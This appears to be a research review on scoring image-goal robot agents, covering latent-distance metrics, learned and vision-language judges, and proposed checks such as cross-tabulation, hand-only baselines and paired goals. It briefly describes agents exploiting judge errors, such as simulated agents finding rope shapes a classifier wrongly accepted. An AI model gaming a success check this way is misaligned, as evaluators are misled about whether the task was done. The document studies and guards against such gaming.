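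It isn't entirely clear how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues describe 50 trials for each method of evaluation. If those trials were separate, the counts would normally differ somewhat. But eight of the nonzero counts match exactly, more than separate trials would likely produce, so people may have relabelled some of the same episodes.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 automatic trials of moving a toy eggplant into a sink and found three false successes, which they trace to failed resets. If the eggplant was still in the sink when the next trial began, the classifier could be right about the final image, but the trial would not test the policy. The solved-start problem therefore also occurs on physical robots. They suggest that a person check the report afterwards, which takes one or two minutes for 50 trials.

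### Vision-language models as judges

A classifier like AutoEval's needs new training images for every scene, but a vision-language model can in principle judge any task from a recording and a written instruction.

*OSCAR* (2026) used such a model to score robot videos and first checked it on 100 real RoboArena clips, half of them successes. It agreed with the human label on 78. It passed 10% of the failures and missed about a third of the successes. If those error rates hold, an agent with a true success rate of p will get a measured rate of

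0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

An agent that always fails would score 10%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 55%. Inverting the formula can correct a measured rate, but only if the new agent's failures are about as easy to recognise as those in the 100 clips. An agent trained to match a goal image may fail in ways that look more like success.

A specially trained judge can do much better on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained one on 52,598 episode records. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new episodes with the same model of robot. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.) The judge scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 99.3% of the time on the familiar robot and 89.0% of the time on 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots. The original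 model, without this training, did so 90.0% of the time on the unfamiliar episodes.

*FailBench* (2026) found the same weakness more widely when it tested judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. All five specialised judges that allowed a direct comparison did worse than the general models they were built from. Judges were reliable when they could recognise a failure by seeing which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on physical contact. No model had a balanced accuracy above 60% on contact-heavy assembly tasks.

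These judges are good at detecting failures such as an untouched puck, which is fairly encouraging for image-goal agents that push or carry objects. The result is poor for tasks such as plugging in a cable, where the judge would have to see whether the parts had connected.

### Training against the judge

None of these recent accuracy figures comes from policies trained on the judge's verdicts. AutoEval and RoboArena tested existing policies, and the tests of vision-language judges used recorded attempts. Error rates could be much higher for a policy trained on the verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Examples include the hand in front of the camera and FLO, whose simulated agents found rope shapes that its success classifier wrongly accepted.

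Atreya and colleagues raise this concern about their own system. They think it is less likely while robot policies are still so limited, but leave it to future work, along with deliberately false ratings from evaluators.

An image-goal agent that trains only on latent distance is in a better position, since its training doesn't use the judge. This separation between training and judging weakens if researchers use the judge to choose among many saved versions of the agent, because they may keep the version that benefits most from the judge's errors. It could also weaken if the judge and the agent rely on similar vision networks, which may miss the same details. These papers don't test either possibility.

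## Checks that would expose an embedding-only match

Researchers can detect embedding-only matches by recording a few more numbers per test episode and choosing goals carefully. The checks below work for both reinforcement learning agents and latent planners. Checks marked "Proposal" have not been run in this form in any of these papers.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
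| Cross-tabulate final latent distance with pass or fail | Small latent distance without success | Faults in the success test itself | Logging | Proposal |
| Print hand and object distances beside their starting values | An object that never moved | An object knocked into place by accident | Logging; a ruler on a robot | End distances in Hara and Suzuki; the full set is a proposal |
| Goals built in pairs | An agent that ignores part of the goal image | A constant error in placement | New goal images | Proposal for agents |
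| Hand-only controller | Scores that need no handling of the object | An agent that moves the object slightly | One scripted run | Proposal |
| Re-score final images with a second encoder | Quirks of the agent's own encoder | Blind spots that both encoders share | Seconds of computing | Used by Nair and colleagues in 2019 |
| Compare two ways of choosing a checkpoint | A misleading distance that picks a worse agent | Faults in every saved version | Extra test episodes | Proposal |
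| Several training runs, with intervals | A result that depends on luck | A fault common to all runs | Full retraining | Common practice |

### Latent distance against outcome

Suppose an agent runs 200 episodes, and the researchers record both its final latent distance and whether it passed the success test.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance below the threshold | 85 | 75 | 160 |
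| Latent distance above the threshold | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The agent succeeds 80% of the time by latent distance, but its true success rate is 45%. Of the 160 apparent successes, 75 (47%) are embedding-only matches. If a paper reported only the totals of 160 apparent and 90 true successes, readers could tell only that there were between 70 and 110 embedding-only matches.

In 35 of the 110 failures, the latent distance was also above the threshold, which suggests a problem with learning or search. In the five successes above the threshold, the object may be in place while the arm is somewhere else. Since the other 75 failures already have a small latent distance, training this agent for longer on the same reward probably won't help much.

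The result depends on the threshold, so researchers should choose it before the test and also report the table for a few other values. Agents like those of Khazatsky and colleagues already have a threshold, the ε in their reward. For other agents, researchers could convert the physical tolerance into a latent distance using Wu and colleagues' method. A rank correlation between the two distances needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how many matches are embedding-only.

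For a latent planner, the table should use the latent distance measured on the image that the actions produce. *PhyLatent* (2026) separates this from the predicted goal cost, which the planner computes before acting. The predicted cost can reflect a predictor error, which isn't an embedding-only match.

Researchers should also log the latent distance at the start. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) reports average latent, pixel and object distances for RIG-style agents. On the pushing task, CC-RIG and Skew-Fit both had a latent distance of 0.000, but their object distances were 0.188 and 0.100. CC-RIG's object distance was about nine times the 0.021 of an oracle that used true positions.

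Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the zeros may reflect "specialized optimization for VAE metrics". It seems at least as likely that the encoder collapsed, which would make the latent distance zero from the start. The starting latent distances would distinguish the two explanations. Without them, ranking these agents by latent distance means little, especially since each has its own encoder.

### Hand and object distances beside their starting values

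In the hand-and-puck example, one check is to compare an agent that moves only its hand with one that moves the puck most of the way but leaves its hand 8 cm out of place.

| | Start | Hand-only agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand distance (cm) | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Puck distance (cm) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Mean of the two (cm) | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Latent distance | 31.6 | 10 | 8.2 |

The two agents have the same pooled mean and similar latent distances, but the separate rows show that the second agent moved the puck 80% of the way to its goal and the first brought it no closer. Without the starting column, a final puck distance of 10 cm would look like a clumsy push even if the puck never moved.

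Comparing the final distance from the goal with the starting distance can show when an agent did worse than if it had stood still. Singh re-examined 37 failed LeWorldModel episodes with distant goals on Two-Room and found that 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

### Goals built in pairs

Researchers often take goal images from recordings. In recordings of random play, the arm seldom touches the object, so most frames show the object where it started. An agent can match such a goal by moving only the arm.

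Even in recordings of skilled behaviour, an object can start within tolerance of its goal when the interval is short. Hara and Suzuki used successful demonstrations for the stack and coffee tasks, and this happened in 49% of stack trials and 65% of coffee trials.

The simplest remedy is to keep only goals that require the object to move. In its analysis of failures on Cube, *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) examines the 127 of 350 held-out tasks in which the cube starts off the table and must move more than 4 cm. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) counts starts that already meet the goal as successes on Cube, to follow LeWorldModel's evaluation, but redraws them on another benchmark.

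Filtering doesn't remove every shortcut, because the hand and the object move together in a recording. An agent that copies the arm's pose closely enough may carry the object along. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* provides evidence of this. The latent planner solved none of the 72 Meta-World object episodes when it aimed at the final goal image. With the same latent distance, it solved 65 when it aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. Testing with nearby goals from recordings can therefore hide the fact that a latent distance gives the object too little weight.

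Goals built in pairs break the link between hand and object. The researchers choose two hand poses and two puck positions, photograph or render all four combinations, and run the agent towards each from the same start. For two goals with the same hand pose, they can then compute how much the puck responds to the goal:

R = (x₂ − x₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the puck's two goal positions along a line, and x₁ and x₂ are where it ends up. If the goals are at 0 and 20 cm and the puck ends at 3 and 5 cm, R is (5 − 3)/(20 − 0) = 0.1, so the agent nearly ignores the puck's position in the goal image. With a tolerance of 4 cm, it would still count as reaching the first goal. Two goal images with the same puck position but different hand poses give the same measure for the hand.

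This applies the idea of the swapped-goal control to the agent's behaviour. R can equal 1 when both pucks miss by the same amount in the same direction, so it doesn't replace object distance.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a related test for robots that follow written instructions. It moves the requested object to new places and reports reaching and success separately. When a ketchup bottle was in one of the new places, the policy π0.5 reached it in every episode but never completed the task.

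### A controller that moves only the hand

A hand-only controller moves the hand to its pose in the goal image and doesn't try to move anything else. It's a stricter baseline than doing nothing because it gets whatever score an agent can achieve without handling the object.

Hara and Suzuki didn't test a hand-only controller, but its success rate can be estimated from their trial counts. A perfect hand-only controller would pass nearly every trial in which the object starts within tolerance, provided it didn't drop or bump the object.

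| Task | Estimated hand-only success | LeWorldModel's success |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | About 49% | 30.1% |
| Coffee | About 65% | 34.1% |
| Push-T | At most about 43% | 91.5% |

On stack and coffee, LeWorldModel scores lower than a controller that moves only the hand and never tries to move an object. But LeWorldModel solved 16% of the stack trials that required the cube to move, and the hand-only controller would solve almost none, so the lower score doesn't mean LeWorldModel is worse at handling objects. The comparison shows that a controller can reach 30% overall success on stack without handling objects. On Push-T, by contrast, LeWorldModel must have moved the block in many of its successes.

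The baseline also gives a reference value for latent distance. In a simulator, researchers can place the hand at its goal pose, leave the object where it started, render the scene and encode the image. If the agent's final latent distance is about the same as this image's, the fall in latent distance doesn't show that the agent moved the object. On a robot, researchers can run the controller using only the goal pose's joint angles, if someone recorded them when taking the goal picture.

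### A second encoder

Researchers can also encode the final and goal images with a network that wasn't used to train the agent. If the agent reached a state that differs from the goal but that its own encoder maps close to it, the second encoder will probably give a large distance. Using one outside encoder for every agent also puts their latent distances on a common scale, which Nguyen and colleagues' comparison lacked.

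Two encoders can miss the same error, though. The table gives the ratios behind the Meta-World comparison in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*. Each ratio is the effect of a 5 cm hand movement on image distance, divided by the effect of an object being just off target.

| Image representation | Ratio across nine object tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | Roughly 2 to 14 |
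| CLIP | 1.0 to 16 |

These encoders differ in training data and method, but nearly all of them give more weight to the arm on every task. The robot covers about half of the image and accounts for 72–79% of the squared distance between DINOv2 features. An agent that matched only its arm to the goal image could therefore score well under any of them.

Cube may be as difficult. For four of the models that Min and colleagues tested there, the rank correlation between latent distance and the real outcome was between −0.04 and 0.04, so using another of those models to check a match would provide very little evidence.

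A second encoder would provide a better check if it encoded a different part of the scene. Researchers could mask the robot in both images before encoding them, or crop both to the area around the object. This is a proposal, but the benefit of ignoring the robot's pixels in *Know Thyself* suggests that it could work well.

### Choosing which saved version to test

Training produces many saved versions of an agent, called checkpoints, and researchers have to pick one. Picking the checkpoint with the smallest latent distance may favour the one that best exploits a flaw in the embedding. Picking by privileged state avoids this, but a user without access to that state couldn't reproduce the result.

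Fu and colleagues kept the LeWAM checkpoint with the lowest error in predicting actions on held-out recordings, and didn't use task success to choose it. A user with the same recordings could choose a checkpoint the same way.

Choosing the best checkpoint and reporting its score on the same test episodes also inflates the score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and each runs 50 test episodes. The best of them will typically score about 63% by luck. Real checkpoints can also vary a lot. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which doesn't involve image goals, a typical run of one kind of agent had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points in its score over the last 20 checkpoints.

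The most informative check is to select a version of the policy twice on a separate set of episodes, once by latent distance and once by privileged state, and then test both versions on new episodes. The version selected by latent distance gives the result a user could expect. The gap between the two results shows how much performance is lost by selecting with a misleading distance.

### Reporting across training runs

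Two training runs of the same method can produce quite different agents, because the network's starting weights and the exploration depend on random numbers. A number called the seed fixes these random numbers. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, is the usual reference for how to report intervals when there are only a few runs.

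Readers need to check whether the seeds vary the test episodes or the training run. Yang and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over five evaluation seeds, which measures how results change between sets of test episodes but not between training runs. *PACE-WM* (2026) uses three training seeds. On one of its Cube tests, the planner succeeded 86.7% of the time with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, compared with 77.3% and 25.7 points for the next-best variant.

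A standard deviation measures the spread between runs, while a confidence interval measures the uncertainty in their mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the common formula for a 95% interval, μ ± 1.96σ/√n, where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and n the number of runs. For PACE-WM's 86.7%, the formula gives ±18 points. But with only three runs, the multiplier should be 4.30 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to ±40 points. The 9-point lead could therefore easily be chance.

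The bootstrap is a common alternative. It draws runs at random with replacement, averages them, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this with 50 training runs per variant. With three runs there are only ten possible combinations to draw, so the interval is crude.

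The share of embedding-only matches needs an interval too. In the worked example, 75 out of 160 gives an interval of 39–55%, but this applies to only one trained agent. If five training runs had shares of 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the mean would still be 47%, with an interval of about 22–72%.

When researchers can train each agent only once, they can at least test every agent on the same starts and goals. Hara and Suzuki did this with 2,000 trials and used McNemar's test, which considers only the trials where two agents get different results. The test can detect small differences between two trained models, but it can't determine whether a retrained pair would differ in the same way.

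### Two minimum sets

The numbers of episodes and runs here are judgement calls. For simulation, a reasonable minimum is:

1. Use at least 200 episodes in which the object must move farther than the tolerance, half of them with goals built in pairs.
2. Log the latent distance, hand distance and each object distance at the start and end, and apply the success test at the final step.
3. Print the cross-tabulation and the separate distances.
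4. Run the zero-action and hand-only baselines on the same episodes.
5. Train at least five times, fix the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance, and give intervals across runs.

For a physical robot, it could be:

1. Run 20 trials, made up of five sets of four paired goals.
2. Measure each object's starting and final distance from its goal, and read the hand's position from the joints.
3. Run the hand-only controller once for each goal.
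4. Have someone who doesn't know which agent is running judge each trial from beside the robot.
5. Publish the start, final and goal images, and state how many agents were trained and how the tested one was chosen.

The published images would let other researchers re-score the trials with any encoder, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Privileged measurements and cost

True positions can be used to score an agent that is meant to learn from images without them, because a measurement used only for scoring doesn't change what the agent learns from. Nair and colleagues scored RIG this way. Even SCALE, which Hu and colleagues trained with privileged state, plans from images alone.

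The objection is stronger when privileged state influences the choice of checkpoint or settings for the reported agent. It also applies to tasks such as folding a cloth, where a short list of positions can't describe success. Human judgement is the better measure for these tasks, and the cross-tabulation works just as well with a judge's verdict in place of the success test.

The other objection is that these checks take extra work, but in simulation most of the logging adds very little, because the program already computes the latent distance and holds the true state. Checking a planner's candidates as Zhang and Li did requires a simulator that can return to the same exact state repeatedly, but the cross-tabulation needs only data from the end of each episode.

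Retraining takes the most time, especially on a robot. RIG needed about an hour of robot time to collect 10,000 samples for the reaching task, and it used 25,000 samples for pushing. At the same rate, five pushing runs would take about 12 hours, and someone would have to watch the robot. That's why the robot list includes the number of trained agents but doesn't require five. Measuring the puck's position with a ruler before and after each of 20 trials would probably take less than an hour.
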